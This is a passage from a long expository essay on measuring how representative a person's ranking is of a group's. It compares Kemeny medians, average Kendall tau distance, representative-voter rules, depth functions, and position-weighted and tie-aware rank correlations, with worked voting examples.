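The model assumes that all members are equally skilled and independent, and that all pairs are equally hard to judge. With a different pattern of errors, a different ranking can be the best estimate. For example, if probability fell exponentially with some other distance, the best estimate would minimise the total of that distance instead. So the statistical argument supports counting pairs only if people make mistakes pair by pair.

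Le Caillec and colleagues note that the Kemeny, Borda and Copeland rankings are the same when the votes satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A's share of the vote against C is at least as large as both A's share against B and B's share against C. Copeland's method ranks options by their majority wins minus their losses. The nine-person group's votes satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and all three methods give ABCD.

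A more basic objection is that preferences may have no true ranking. The nine people can be right or wrong if they are ranking projects by how fast each will finish, but if they are ranking restaurants, those who hold BADC have different tastes, and the score has no error to estimate. If opinions scatter around a single ranking, we could keep the formula and treat T as that ranking, so that a person's distance measures how unusual they are. This doesn't work for a group split into opposing camps. When there is no true ranking, the median has to be justified by arguments that don't need one, such as Young and Levenglick's, whose conditions concern only how the result depends on the votes.

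### Majorities and compromises

Bhattacharya and Gravel argue for the majority relation on the grounds that it has the smallest total distance to the members' preferences. This argument doesn't depend on there being a true ranking either. It holds only for some distance measures, and they prove exactly which ones.

Their condition uses compromises, where a compromise between two preferences is a preference that respects everything they agree on. This is Kemeny's betweenness, extended to all complete preferences (those that compare every two options), including cyclic ones such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If each preference is written as a set of ordered pairs, where AB means that A is at least as high as B, a compromise contains every pair that both preferences contain and no pair that both lack. A distance is additive over compromises if going from one preference to another through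 a compromise is never longer than going directly.

Their first theorem is that, for any such distance, a complete preference has the smallest total distance to the members exactly when it agrees with every strict majority. Their second theorem is the converse, that a distance must be additive over compromises if the preferences that agree with every strict majority always have the smallest total.

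The proof of the first theorem changes one ordered pair at a time. Suppose two preferences P and Q are the same except that Q contains AB and P does not. If a member's preference contains AB, then Q is a compromise between P and that member. Additivity means that moving from P to Q brings the group's preference closer to the member by exactly d(P,Q). If a member's preference doesn't contain AB, then P is a compromise between Q and the member, and the move takes the group's preference further away by the same amount. The total distance therefore falls by

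d(P,Q) × (members whose preference contains AB - members whose preference does not).

Adding a pair that most members hold lowers the total, and so does removing a pair that most members lack. Such steps can turn any preference into the majority relation, first by adding pairs and then by removing them, without raising the total at any step.

In the nine-person group, this takes BACD to ABCD in two steps. Adding AB puts A and B in a tie at the top. This moves the ranking 1/2 closer to the five members who have AB in their preferences and 1/2 further from the four who do not, so the total distance falls from 10 to 9.5. Removing BA, which only four members have, lowers it to 9.

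For the converse, suppose that a distance is not additive over compromises. Then for some R and T with a compromise S between them, d(R,S) + d(S,T) is greater than d(R,T). Take a group of two people, one holding R and the other T. S agrees with them wherever they agree, and the vote is tied everywhere else, so S agrees with every strict majority. But S's total distance to the two people is d(R,S) + d(S,T), while R's is only d(R,T), so S is not the closest ranking to the group.

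Spearman's distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each option's position, fails in this way because the distances through a compromise ranking need not add up to the direct distance. For example, BAC is a compromise between ABC and CBA. ABC is 1.41 from BAC and BAC is 2.45 from CBA, for a total of 3.86, but ABC is only 2.83 from CBA.

Larger groups give the converse result without any ties. Suppose the distance between any two different rankings is 1, and five people rank four options: two choose ABCD, two choose BADC and one chooses BACD. The fifth person breaks the ties between A and B and between C and D, so BACD agrees with every pairwise majority and is the Kemeny ranking. But its total distance from the five rankings is 4, while ABCD's is 3.

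These theorems support the majority relation more than they support Kemeny's distance. Many distances are additive over compromises, because each pair of options can have its own weight. If no majority is tied and there are no cycles, all of these distances give the group the same median, but the members' distances from it may differ. If the order of A and B counts three times as much as that of any other pair, the nine-person group's median is still ABCD, but people who hold BACD are now at distance 3 from it, while those who hold ABDC are still at distance 1. When the majorities form a cycle, the median itself can depend on the weights. If the order of A and C counts four times as much as that of any other pair for the seven people above, ABC is no longer the median, because going against the 4–3 majority for C over A now adds more to the total distance than going against either 5–2 majority.

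If the group's pairwise majorities have no cycles or ties, the median ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so a person's distance from it is the number of pairs on which that person disagreed with the majority. This interpretation requires no assumption about a true ranking or about error. The count doesn't reflect the size of each majority, but a person's average distance to the other members does.

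### From individual scores to the group's agreement

The members' distances can also be combined into a measure of how much the group agrees. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* defines the agreement index as the average margin over all pairs, with each margin expressed as a share of the group. It is 1 if everyone holds the same ranking and 0 if every pair is tied.

If there are no cycles, the index depends only on the members' average distance to the median. On any pair, the two sides' shares add up to 1, so the margin as a share of the group is 1 minus twice the smaller side's share. The median goes against only the smaller side, so adding up the smaller sides' shares over all pairs gives the members' average distance to it. This means that

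agreement index = 1 - 2 × (average distance to the median) / (number of pairs).

The nine-person group's margins are 1, 1, 7, 9, 9 and 9, which add up to 36. Dividing 36 by nine people and six pairs gives 0.67. The average distance to the median is 1, which gives the same result, 1 - 2/6 = 0.67.

The right-hand side is the members' average Kendall's tau with the median, so it can serve as a benchmark for each person's score. A tau of 0.67 is exactly average in this group but would be far below average in a group with an agreement index of 0.9.

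Economists and computer scientists have studied similar averages as measures of a group's cohesiveness or diversity. In *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, Alcalde–Unzu and Vorsatz (2012) characterise a family of measures that average an increasing function of the margin over all pairs. One of the diversity indices that Hashemi and Endriss define in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group* is the members' total distance to the majority relation, which rises as the agreement index falls.

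When there are cycles, the agreement index is higher than the members' average tau with the median, because the index counts every majority's margin as agreement and the median has to go against at least one majority. The gap is twice the sum of the margins that the median goes against, divided by the number of members times the number of pairs. The agreement index and average tau are 0.33 and 0.24 for the seven people above, and 0.33 and 0.11 for the three-person cycle. So even the best possible ranking may be a poor summary of such a group's views, and a person's low score may reflect the median's poor fit to the group as much as the person's own.

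## Closeness to the group's members instead of to their median

When the median summarizes a group badly, one alternative is to compare each person with the group's members directly. The most representative person is then the one whose ranking is closest, on average, to the members' rankings. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, call the median "far too crude" a summary for many populations of rankings.

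A person's average distance to the members is their total distance to the members' rankings, divided by the number of members. Members are at distance 0 from themselves, so their own votes add nothing to their totals. This is an advantage over distance to the median, because a member's own vote can pull the median closer to their ranking, as the first section showed.

### What separates the two scores

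Both scores come from the same pairwise counts. As the first section showed, any ranking's total distance to the members is the sum of the smaller sides over all pairs, plus the margins of the pairs on which the ranking goes against the majority. If the majority relation has no cycle, the median goes against no majority, so the Kemeny score equals the sum of the smaller sides. Going against a majority is then the same as departing from the median, which gives

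total distance to the members = Kemeny score + the margins of the pairs on which the ranking departs from the median.

Clémençon, Korba and Sibony (2017), in *Ranking Median Regression*, state this identity in terms of probabilities. If a random member puts one option above another with probability p, disagreeing with the median on that pair raises the average distance to the members by 2|p - 1/2|, which is the margin divided by the number of members. For B and C in the nine-person group, p is 8/9 and the increase is 7/9.

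| Ranking | Members | Margins of its departures | Distance to the median | Total distance to the members | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 2 | none | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| BACD | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| ABDC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| BADC | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 11 | 1.22 |
| ACBD | 1 | 7 | 1 | 16 | 1.78 |

ACBD is closer to the median, but BADC is much closer to the members. The nine totals average 10.7, so by this measure the people who hold BADC are about as typical as the average member, and the person who holds ACBD is the outlier.

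This is because distance to the median counts every departure as 1, however many members it goes against. Someone who puts B above A disagrees with five people and agrees with four, so their total is only 1 higher than if they had sided with the majority. Someone who puts C above B disagrees with eight people and agrees only with themselves, so their total is 7 higher.

Which score is better depends on which kind of disagreement matters. Suppose the group's delegate will vote on each of the six pairs. If we care how often the delegate votes against the majority, the person with ACBD is the better choice, because they would do so once and someone with BADC would do so twice. If we care how many members each vote goes against, the person with BADC is the better choice. Over the six votes, a delegate with BADC would go against a member 11 times, and a delegate with ACBD 16 times.

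When the majorities form a cycle, the median has to go against at least one of them, and a ranking that reverses the median on that pair lowers its total distance from the members by the majority's margin. In the previous section's group of seven, three people hold ABC, two BCA and two CAB. The median, ABC, has a total distance of 8 and goes against the 4–3 majority for C over A. CAB differs from it on two pairs. Agreeing with the majority on A and C lowers the total by 1, but going against the 5–2 majority for B over C raises it by 3, for a total of 10. ACB differs from the median only on B and C, which raises the total by 3 to 11. An outsider who holds ACB would therefore be nearer to the median than the people who hold CAB, but further from the members.

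### Choosing one member to stand for the group

Endriss and Grandi turn each view into a rule for picking the voter whose yes/no answers the group adopts. The distance between two voters is the number of issues on which they differ. The average-voter rule picks the voter with the smallest total distance to all the voters. The majority-voter rule takes the majority's answer on each issue and picks the voter closest to that set of answers.

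In one of their examples, 23 voters answer five questions. The majority says no to all five, by 21–2 on the first question and by 12–11 on each of the others.

| Answers on issues 1 to 5 | Voters | Issues against the majority | Total distance to the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no, no, no, no | 2 | 1 | 65 |
| no, yes, yes, no, no | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| no, no, no, yes, yes | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| no, yes, yes, yes, yes | 1 | 4 | 50 |

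The majority-voter rule picks the two people who said yes only to the first issue, whose total is 65. The average-voter rule picks either of the two groups of ten, whose total is 48. The majority's own answers, which nobody gave, have a total of 46. By the identity, departing from them adds 19 to the total on the first issue and 1 on any other, which explains the gap. Even the voter who opposes the majority on four of the five issues has a total of 50. Answers chosen by tossing a coin would average 57.5, so the majority-voter rule's choice matches the voters worse than chance does.

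Endriss and Grandi also compare how the rules behave when groups merge. Their reinforcement condition is Young and Levenglick's consistency limited to groups in which the same sets of answers occur. If any sets of answers win in both groups, exactly those sets must win when the groups merge. The average-voter rule and Kemeny's rule both satisfy it because total distances add up when groups merge.

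The majority-voter rule doesn't satisfy it. Endriss and Grandi construct two groups of 12 voters in which yes to all five issues is the only set of answers that wins in both. In the first group, issue 4 passes by 7–5 and issue 5 fails by 4–8. In the second group, these two results are swapped. Five yeses are therefore at distance 1 from the majority's answers in each group. In the merged group, both issues fail by 11–13, so five yeses are at distance 2, and the voters who said yes only to issues 1 and 2 win at distance 1. The rule fails because it uses only the majority's answers in each group, which leave out the margins that determine the majority in the merged group.

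Despite these differences, either rule's choice has a total distance less than twice the smallest possible one (unless the voters are unanimous, when both are zero). Endriss and Grandi prove this by comparing answers issue by issue, and they mention a simpler proof that uses the triangle inequality, the condition that a detour never shortens a distance. Let M be the majority's answers, W the voter closest to M, and V any other voter. Then

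d(W,V) ≤ d(W,M) + d(M,V) ≤ 2 d(M,V),

where the second step holds because W is at least as close to M as V is. Adding this up over all the voters shows that W's total is at most twice M's. It is strictly less, because W is at distance 0 from W. The average-voter rule picks the voter with the smallest total, so its choice does at least as well as W.

This guarantee is useful because a badly chosen voter can be much worse. If all but one of n voters agree and the rule picks the one who opposes them on everything, the total is n - 1 times the smallest possible total. But no rule that has to pick a voter can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose there are n voters and n issues, and each voter says yes only to their own issue. The majority's answers (no to everything) have a total of n, and every voter has a total of 2(n - 1). For five voters the totals are 5 and 8, and the ratio approaches 2 as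 n grows.

#### What carries over to rankings

For rankings, the issues are the pairs of options, so the number of issues on which two people differ is the Kendall tau distance. The answers must together form a ranking, which can only raise the smallest possible total, so both rules' choices still have totals below twice the Kemeny score. Endriss and Grandi note that researchers already knew a slightly weaker version of this bound for the average-voter rule on rankings. As far as they know, nobody had applied the majority-voter rule to rankings before.

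The examples also work for rankings. If ten options are split into five pairs, and everyone ranks both options in the first pair above both in the second, and so on down the list, then people can differ only on the order within each pair, which gives five independent yes/no questions. Written this way, the 23 voters' rankings have a single median and no cycle, and the two people nearest to the median have the largest total distance to the members.

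If the majority relation has no cycle, the majority-voter rule picks the member nearest to the median ranking. If it has a cycle, the rule compares each member's ranking with the majority relation, which isn't a ranking. Among the seven people whose majorities form a cycle, everyone disagrees with exactly one majority, so the majority-voter rule ties all seven. The average-voter rule picks the three whose ranking is ABC.

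In the nine-person group, both rules pick one of the two people whose ranking is ABCD. If neither can attend the meeting, the majority-voter rule leaves a tie among the people with BACD, ABDC and ACBD, while the average-voter rule excludes the person with ACBD.

*Representative-Voter Rules*, a talk by Endriss (2014), describes two more ways to choose. The plurality-voter rule picks the full set of answers that the most voters gave. In the nine-person group it leaves a four-way tie, because four of the rankings have two holders each. The ranked-voter rule settles the issues one at a time, starting with the largest majority, and always keeps at least one voter who agrees with all the answers so far. For the nine people, the three unanimous pairs exclude nobody, then the 8–1 majority for B over C excludes ACBD, and the two 5–4 majorities leave ABCD. Like the majority-voter rule, this rule compares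 people with the majority, but it also takes the margins into account.

### The depth of a ranking

In statistics, the depth of a point measures how central it is in a cloud of data. Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions*, extend the idea to rankings. The depth of a ranking is

(the largest possible distance between two rankings) - (the expected distance from this ranking to a random member's).

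The largest possible distance between rankings of four options is 6, so in the nine-person group ABCD has a depth of 5, BADC 4.78 and ACBD 4.22. Depth puts people in the same order as average distance to the members, except that a larger depth means a closer ranking. Subtracting the average distance from the maximum only keeps the score from going below zero. If members' rankings are spread evenly over all possible rankings, every ranking of four options has a depth of 3, so none is more central than another.

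Goibert and colleagues list four properties that a depth should have:

- Invariance: renaming the options changes nothing.
- Maximality at the center: if the members' rankings are symmetric around some ranking, that ranking is the deepest.
- Local monotonicity: a step away from the deepest ranking lowers the depth.
- Global monotonicity: of any two rankings, the one further from the deepest ranking has less depth.

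The depth based on Kendall tau distance always has the first property. Goibert and colleagues prove that it also has the second and third if the majority relation has no ties or cycles.

The nine-person group has neither, but local monotonicity as they define it fails there. Their definition covers any two rankings whose distances from the median differ by 1, such as ACBD and BADC, and BADC is deeper even though it is further from the median. The proof covers only pairs in which the further ranking comes from the nearer one by swapping two neighbours that were in the median's order. For those pairs, the result follows directly from the identity, because the swap adds one departure and its margin. ACBD and BADC are three swaps apart, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

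Global monotonicity would make the two scores agree about everyone, but it needs much stronger conditions. Goibert and colleagues prove it for groups whose majorities are all nearly the same size. Their proof requires the difference between the largest and smallest majorities' shares to be less than the amount by which the smallest share exceeds one half, divided by the number of pairs of options. With four options and a smallest majority of 75%, no majority could be larger than about 79%.

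The margin identity allows slightly more variation in the margins. When two rankings depart from the median on the same pair, that pair adds equally to both totals, so only the other departures matter. Four options make six pairs, so the nearer ranking can have at most two departures of its own, and the further one must have at least one more. The nearer ranking therefore always has the smaller total if the largest margin is less than one and a half times the smallest. If the smallest majority is 75%, for example, the others can be as large as just under 87.5%. The allowed variation shrinks as options are added, and with ten options the largest margin can be only about 4.5% bigger than the smallest. In the nine-person group, the largest margin is nine times the smallest.

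So the two scores will usually disagree about some rankings, though not always about rankings that anyone holds.

The two measures do agree on the best possible ranking. The deepest ranking has the smallest average distance to the members, so it is the Kemeny ranking, whether or not anyone holds it. Aubin, Rolland and colleagues (2026), in *Deepest voting on rankings*, build voting rules on this idea. The winner is the favourite option of the deepest voter, who may be fictitious. With the Kendall tau distance, this is Kemeny's winner, which is always the option that beats every other by majority, if there is one. With the squared differences in the options' positions, it is Borda's winner. If three people hold ABC and two hold BCA, the first rule elects A and the second elects B. Choosing a representative close to the members therefore still requires choosing a distance, as using the median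 does.

A depth doesn't have to depend on exactly how far apart rankings are. The one in *Simultaneous Inference for Centre-Outward Rankings of Random Objects* (2026) uses only which of two objects is closer to a random member of the group, which is more like a vote between them.

Goibert and colleagues also use depth to find unusual rankings. In one simulation they mixed 215 rankings of ten items, scattered around one center, with 35 scattered around another center 15 disagreements away. The depths clearly separated the two sets, although they were calculated without knowing which set each ranking came from. In another, they took 10,000 loosely clustered rankings of twelve items and added 2,000 that clustered around the reverse order. They then removed the least deep rankings until the majority relation had no cycles or ties. This removed mostly the added rankings, and the median of those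 that remained was far more accurate. These results support using average distance to identify people who are unlike most of the group, but they don't show that such people are mistaken, because anyone in a small enough minority has a low depth.

### The case for a single reference ranking

Supporters of the median can reply that their score is easier to explain. The group publishes one ranking, and anyone can check their own against it. If the majority's judgements contain no cycle, the score is the share of those judgements that a person agrees with, which is five out of six for ACBD and four out of six for BADC.

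A person's average distance to the members determines how often that person agrees with a random member about a random pair, which is 70% of the time for ACBD and 80% for BADC. These percentages are harder to judge than agreement with the median, because the best possible score depends on the group, while the best possible agreement with the median is always 100%. In the nine-person group, even the median agrees with the members only 83% of the time. Among the 23 voters, the majority's answers reach just 60%, so a score of 58% is close to the best possible.

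A deeper objection to average distance is that it gives more weight to pairs the members agree on, but people can agree about trivial things and split evenly on the question they care about most. Bhattacharya and Gravel interpret a pair's weight as the dissimilarity of its two options, which doesn't depend on how anyone votes. As the previous section showed, such weights leave the median unchanged when there are no cycles or ties, so a supporter of the median can keep the same reference ranking and separately decide how much each pair should count.

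The median also does better when the options have a correct order and the group is large enough to find it. Consider the Mallows model with q = 1/2, so that each additional error halves a ranking's probability, and eight options whose true order is ABCDEFGH. From the formula that Goibert and colleagues give for this model, 67% of members order two neighbouring options correctly, 76% do so for options two places apart, and 84% for options three places apart. Compare two people:

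- One holds DABCEFGH, which moves D to the top. This is 3 errors, and it raises the average distance to the members by 0.33 + 0.52 + 0.68 = 1.53.
- The other holds BADCFEHG, which swaps four pairs of neighbours. This is 4 errors, and it raises the average distance by 4 × 0.33 = 1.33.

The person with more errors is closer to the members because many members make the same errors. In a large group, the median will almost certainly be the true order, so distance to the median counts each person's errors exactly, while average distance wrongly favors the person with more errors. In a group of nine, the median is much less certain to be the true order, and the previous section's estimates give the people who ranked the items ACBD and BADC almost the same number of expected errors.

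That uncertainty also weakens the claim that the median is a fixed reference. Suppose one of the two people who hold ABCD changes to BACD. The majority changes from 5–4 for A over B to 5–4 for B over A, and the median becomes BACD. The distance to the median falls from 2 to 1 for the people with BADC and rises from 1 to 2 for those with ABDC, although none of them changed their rankings. Their total distances to the members change by only 1, from 11 to 10 for BADC and from 10 to 11 for ABDC. By the triangle inequality, when one member's ranking changes, nobody else's total can change by more than the distance between that member's old and new rankings.

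This stability helps when only a sample of the group provides rankings. Under a bound proved by Goibert and colleagues, if 1,000 randomly chosen members rank four options, there is at least a 95% chance that every ranking's average distance in the sample is within about 0.35 of its true value. The median has no such guarantee when a majority is thin. In a sample of that size, a true majority of 51% would appear as a minority about one time in four, and everyone's distance to the median would change as a result.

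## Distances that give some disagreements more weight than others

Distance to the median and average distance to the members are both based on counting reversed pairs, and a reversed pair at the bottom of the ranking adds as much as one at the top. Critics think this count measures the wrong thing. Nishimura and Ok use the 2020 US presidential election as an example. Suppose four voters all rank the Trump and Biden tickets above the Green and Libertarian ones. Two of them differ only over Trump and Biden, so they vote for opposing candidates. The other two both prefer Trump and differ only over the Green and Libertarian tickets, so they vote the same way. The Kendall tau distance between the two voters is 1 in both cases.

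### How often two people would choose differently

Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, define the distance between two rankings as the probability that they lead to different choices from a randomly drawn set of available options. Four options form eleven sets of two or more: six pairs, four triples and the full set. BACD leads to a different choice from ABCD in the four sets that contain both A and B, and ABDC does so only in CD. ACBD does so in BC and BCD, because B and C must be available and A must not. In general, swapping two neighbours changes the choice when both are available and nothing ranked above them is. Each option ranked below them doubles the number of such sets, because it can be present or absent.

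| Ranking compared with ABCD | Pairs with different choices | Triples | Full set | All eleven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACD | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 | yes | 4 of 11 |
| ACBD | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 | no | 2 of 11 |
| ABDC | 1 of 6 | none | no | 1 of 11 |
| BADC | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 | yes | 5 of 11 |

The last column gives the distance if all eleven sets are equally likely. If only pairs can come up, the distance is the pair count divided by 6, so Baldiga and Green treat Kemeny's count as a special case. If all four options are always available, only first place matters, so ACBD and ABDC are both at distance 0 from ABCD.

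For the nine people, the median is still ABCD. In each of the eleven sets, the option that most of the nine would choose is the one that ABCD ranks highest, and Baldiga and Green prove that such a ranking has the smallest average distance to the members whatever the chances of the different sets. The person who holds ACBD is now closer to the median than those who hold BACD, but is still the furthest from the members. On average, that person's choices differ from a member's in 4 of the 11 sets, against 2.9 for BACD. The two scores therefore still order these people differently when disagreements are weighted by position.

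### Charging more for swaps near the top

Another approach, from Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*, weights swaps directly by giving each pair of neighbouring places a weight. Their weighted Kendall distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one into the other.

Kemeny's betweenness axiom forces every swap of neighbouring options to have the same weight. Farnoud and Milenkovic replace it with a weaker axiom that lets the weights differ, and they prove that the distances meeting their weaker conditions are exactly the weighted Kendall distances. When swaps near the top weigh more, one way to reach the target ranking with the least total weight is to move its first option up to the top, then its second option up to second place, and so on. This makes as many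 of the swaps as possible low in the list.

For the list of ten cities, they let the cost fall by a tenth with each place, so swapping Melbourne and Vienna costs 1 and swapping Toronto and Calgary, in fourth and fifth place, costs 0.9³, or 0.73. (They print 0.66, which is 0.9⁴.)

Baldiga and Green's distance belongs to this family if all sets of the same size are equally likely. They show that some series of swaps between any two rankings changes the choice from each set at most once, so the distance is the sum of the weights of those swaps. With four options and all sets equally likely, the weights are 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, where each weight is the number of sets whose choice changes. With three options, CBA can become ABC by way of CAB and ACB, which changes the choice from each of the four sets with at least two options once. Going through BCA and BAC instead changes the choice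 from the full set twice, from C to B and then to A.

Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, count the sets of at most k options in which two rankings have different top choices. For k = 2 this is the Kendall tau distance. For k = 3 it is the 3-wise distance, and the ranking with the smallest total 3-wise distance to the members' rankings is the 3-wise Kemeny ranking. Swapping two neighbouring options in a ranking gives a 3-wise distance of 1 for the pair itself plus 1 for each option below them. With four options, the distance is therefore 3 for swapping the top two, 2 for the middle two and 1 for the bottom two.

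Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, defend the 3-wise Kemeny rule by arguing that voters often care only about a shortlist of favourites and order the rest rather randomly. If all disagreements count equally, those over the random part count as much as those over the shortlist and can change the median.

A drawback of the 3-wise rule is that it can put a candidate first even when majorities prefer each of the others. In an example that Gilbert and colleagues take from Baldiga and Green, 49 voters hold the ranking ABC, 48 hold CBA and 3 hold BCA. B beats A by 51–49 and C by 52–48, so the Kemeny ranking, BCA, puts B first, although only 3 of the 100 voters would choose B if all three candidates stood. The 3-wise rule puts A first because ABC has the lowest 3-wise total, 201, compared with 243 for BCA.

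The 3-wise rule treats all options alike and is consistent when groups merge, so by Young and Levenglick's theorem it must violate their Condorcet condition. Phung and Hamel report that an option can lose under the 3-wise rule even with a two-thirds majority against every other option, but that a three-quarters majority against every other option is enough to win.

Whether this counts against the rule depends on what the ranking is for. Farnoud and Milenkovic point out that a web page at the top of half the result lists and the bottom of the other half gets more visits than one that is always in the middle. In the election, A is like the first page and B like the second. Someone who wants to predict visits has reason to put A first, but someone who wants a candidate most voters prefer to each rival does not.

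### Options that are nearly the same

Adding near-copies of an option can change a score without any change of opinion. If a group ranks three options ABC and one person ranks them CAB, they disagree on two of the three pairs, so tau is -0.33. If B is replaced by three almost identical versions, which the group and the person both rank in the order B1, B2, B3, the group's ranking becomes A B1 B2 B3 C and the person's becomes C A B1 B2 B3. They now disagree on four of ten pairs, and tau is +0.2. With k copies of B, tau is 1 - 4/(k + 2), so 38 copies raise it to 0.9, although the person still puts the group's last choice first.

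The order of the copies can also lower the score. If the person ranks the options C A B3 B2 B1, three more pairs are reversed and tau falls from +0.2 to -0.4, even though B1, B2 and B3 hardly differ.

In web search, swapping two nearly identical results should matter little, even at the top of the page. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, therefore weight each reversed pair by the dissimilarity of its two options instead of counting it as 1, so reversing two near-copies adds almost nothing to the distance.

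If the copies are 0.1 apart and every other pair is 1 apart, the person who reverses the copies is at distance 4.3 instead of 7, close to the distance of 4 for the person who keeps them in order.

Similarity weights fix only part of the problem. The distance from ABC to CAB was 2 before B was split into three copies, and it is still 4 with similarity weights. Each of the four reversed pairs is between options that differ, A and C or C and a copy of B, so similarity weighting counts all four in full. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's element weights correct this by counting each reversed pair in proportion to the product of its two options' weights. If A and C each have a weight of 1 and each copy of B has a weight of 1/3, the pair of A and C adds 1 and the three pairs of C with a copy of B add 1 together, so the distance is 2 again. Kumar and Vassilvitskii also prove the converse for whole-number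 weights, that giving an option a weight of 3 has the same effect as replacing it with three copies that always stay together in the same order. An unweighted count on a list with near-copies is therefore equivalent to a weighted count, with weights set by whoever drew up the list.

When the majorities have no ties or cycles, similarity weights don't change the median, and neither do any other weights fixed for each pair of options. Position weights can change it, as the 3-wise rule did in the election.

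People may still find it hard to agree on what counts as similar. Farnoud and colleagues describe a vote that ranks candidates on both merit and diversity, with no more than two information theorists among the top ten. Swapping two information theorists in the ranking leaves the balance between fields unchanged but reverses their order on merit.

### Counting places moved

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option moves from one ranking to the other. BACD is at footrule distance 2 from ABCD, because A and B each move one place.

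Diaconis and Graham (1977), in *Spearman's Footrule as a Measure of Disarray*, proved that the footrule distance F is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance d:

d ≤ F ≤ 2d.

The upper bound holds because each swap of neighbours moves two options by one place each, so it adds at most 2 to F. For the lower bound, the first out-of-place option in the list has to move down and the last has to move up. So somewhere an option that has to move down is followed by one that has to move up, with only correctly placed options between them. If these two are k places apart, each has to move at least k places, because the places between them are already filled correctly. Swapping them therefore lowers F by 2k, and it lowers d by at most 2k - 1, the number of pairs that such a swap can reverse. Repeating this until everything is in place brings both F and d to 0, so F must be at least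 as large as d. Diaconis and Graham also proved the sharper bound d + T ≤ F, where T is the smallest number of swaps of any two options, neighbours or not, that turns one ranking into the other. It follows because each of the swaps above lowers F by at least 1 more than it lowers d. They asked which rankings meet this sharper bound exactly, and Cornwell and McNew (2024) take up the question in *Links and the Diaconis-Graham Inequality*.

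The two measures can still differ within the bounds. BCA and CBA are both at footrule distance 4 from ABC, although BCA keeps the group's order of B and C and CBA reverses everything. Their Kendall tau distances from ABC are 2 and 3. The nine-person example doesn't show this difference, because each member's footrule distance from ABCD is exactly twice the pair count. The choice of measure matters a great deal in the 100-voter election, where the footrule total is lowest for CBA, at 202, compared with 204 for ABC and 292 for BCA.

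| Distance used | Median ranking | Distance for the 49 with ABC | For the 48 with CBA | For the 3 with BCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau | BCA | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3-wise | ABC | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Footrule | CBA | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Which camp is at distance 0 from the median depends on the distance used. The group is split almost evenly between two opposite rankings, so small differences in how a distance treats the three remaining voters are enough to change the median.

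### Ties and options left out

Kendall's own adjustment for ties, tau-b, scores a tied pair 0. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, subtracts the number they order oppositely, and divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs each ranking orders. If either ranking ties everything, the result is 0/0, even when the two rankings are identical.

Emond and Mason argued in 2002 that tau-b should be abandoned because of this and other flaws, and proposed tau-x as a replacement. As Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018) explain in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, the score matrix for tau-x gives a tied pair 1 in both directions instead of 0, because each option is at least as good as the other. Tau-x is the sum of the products of the two rankings' scores, divided by m(m-1). The change in scoring ties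 makes it equal to 1 - 4d/(m(m-1)), where d is the Kemeny distance, so it fits Kemeny's system as Kendall's tau does without ties. D'Ambrosio, in *tau_x*, documents an implementation in the R package ConsRank. Gazeel (2025), in *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties*, set out to define a variant for ties that mean "at the same rank" and found that it coincided with Kemeny's distance.

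The table compares four rankings with ABCD and shows ties in brackets. The last column gives Nishimura and Ok's choice-based distance, which counts the options that one person would accept and the other would not, summed over all eleven sets.

| Ranking | Kemeny distance | Tau-b | Tau-x | Choice-based distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACD | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 8 |
| (AB)(CD) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 5 |
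| A(BCD) | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 5 |
| (ABCD) | 3 | undefined | 0 | 17 |

Tau-b puts A(BCD) closer to ABCD than BACD is, although A(BCD) has the larger Kemeny distance, because tau-b divides by a smaller number when a person ties more pairs. The choice-based distance also puts A(BCD) closer, and for a good reason, since a person with that ranking still picks A whenever it is available. Emond and Mason's supporters would call tau-b's order an error, but the stronger argument against tau-b is that it gives no score to someone who ties everything, while the other three measures do.

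Position weights and ties are also hard to combine. Kumar and Vassilvitskii break ties arbitrarily. Vigna's *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) rejects that approach and defines a weighted version of Kendall's tau that allows ties.

#### Incomplete rankings

People often rank only some of the options, for example when each reviewer reads a few of the proposals. Escobedo and colleagues assume that we learn nothing about where a person would have ranked an option from the fact that they left it unranked. They show that tau-x does not work in this case. If each pair with an unranked option scores 0 but the sum is still divided by m(m-1), a person who ranked two of three options has a tau-x of 1/3 with their own ranking, instead of 1.

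In one example, ten judges assess five options, V1 to V5. Nine of them each rank only two options. Three put V1 above V2, two put V2 above V3, two put V3 above V4 and two put V4 above V5. The tenth judge ties all five. The ranking V1 V2 V3 V4 V5 agrees with these nine judges, but each of them ranked only one of the ten pairs and so adds 0.1 to its tau-x score, for a total of 0.9. The ranking that ties everything scores 1 with the tenth judge and 0 with the rest. Tau-x therefore chooses the tie, giving the tenth judge more weight than the other nine combined.

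Escobedo and colleagues' coefficient divides by the number of pairs that both rankings cover instead of by all pairs. The nine judges then contribute 1 each, and V1 V2 V3 V4 V5 wins by 9 to 1. Any two rankings that share at least two options can reach the full range from -1 to +1.

This change suits its original purpose of giving judges equal influence on the group's ranking, but it is less suited to scoring the judges. If neither ranking has ties, someone who ranked two options can only get +1 or -1, and would get +1 half the time by guessing. Someone who guessed at a ranking of four options would match the group exactly only one time in 24. A list of the members closest to the median would therefore fill up with people who had ranked very few options.

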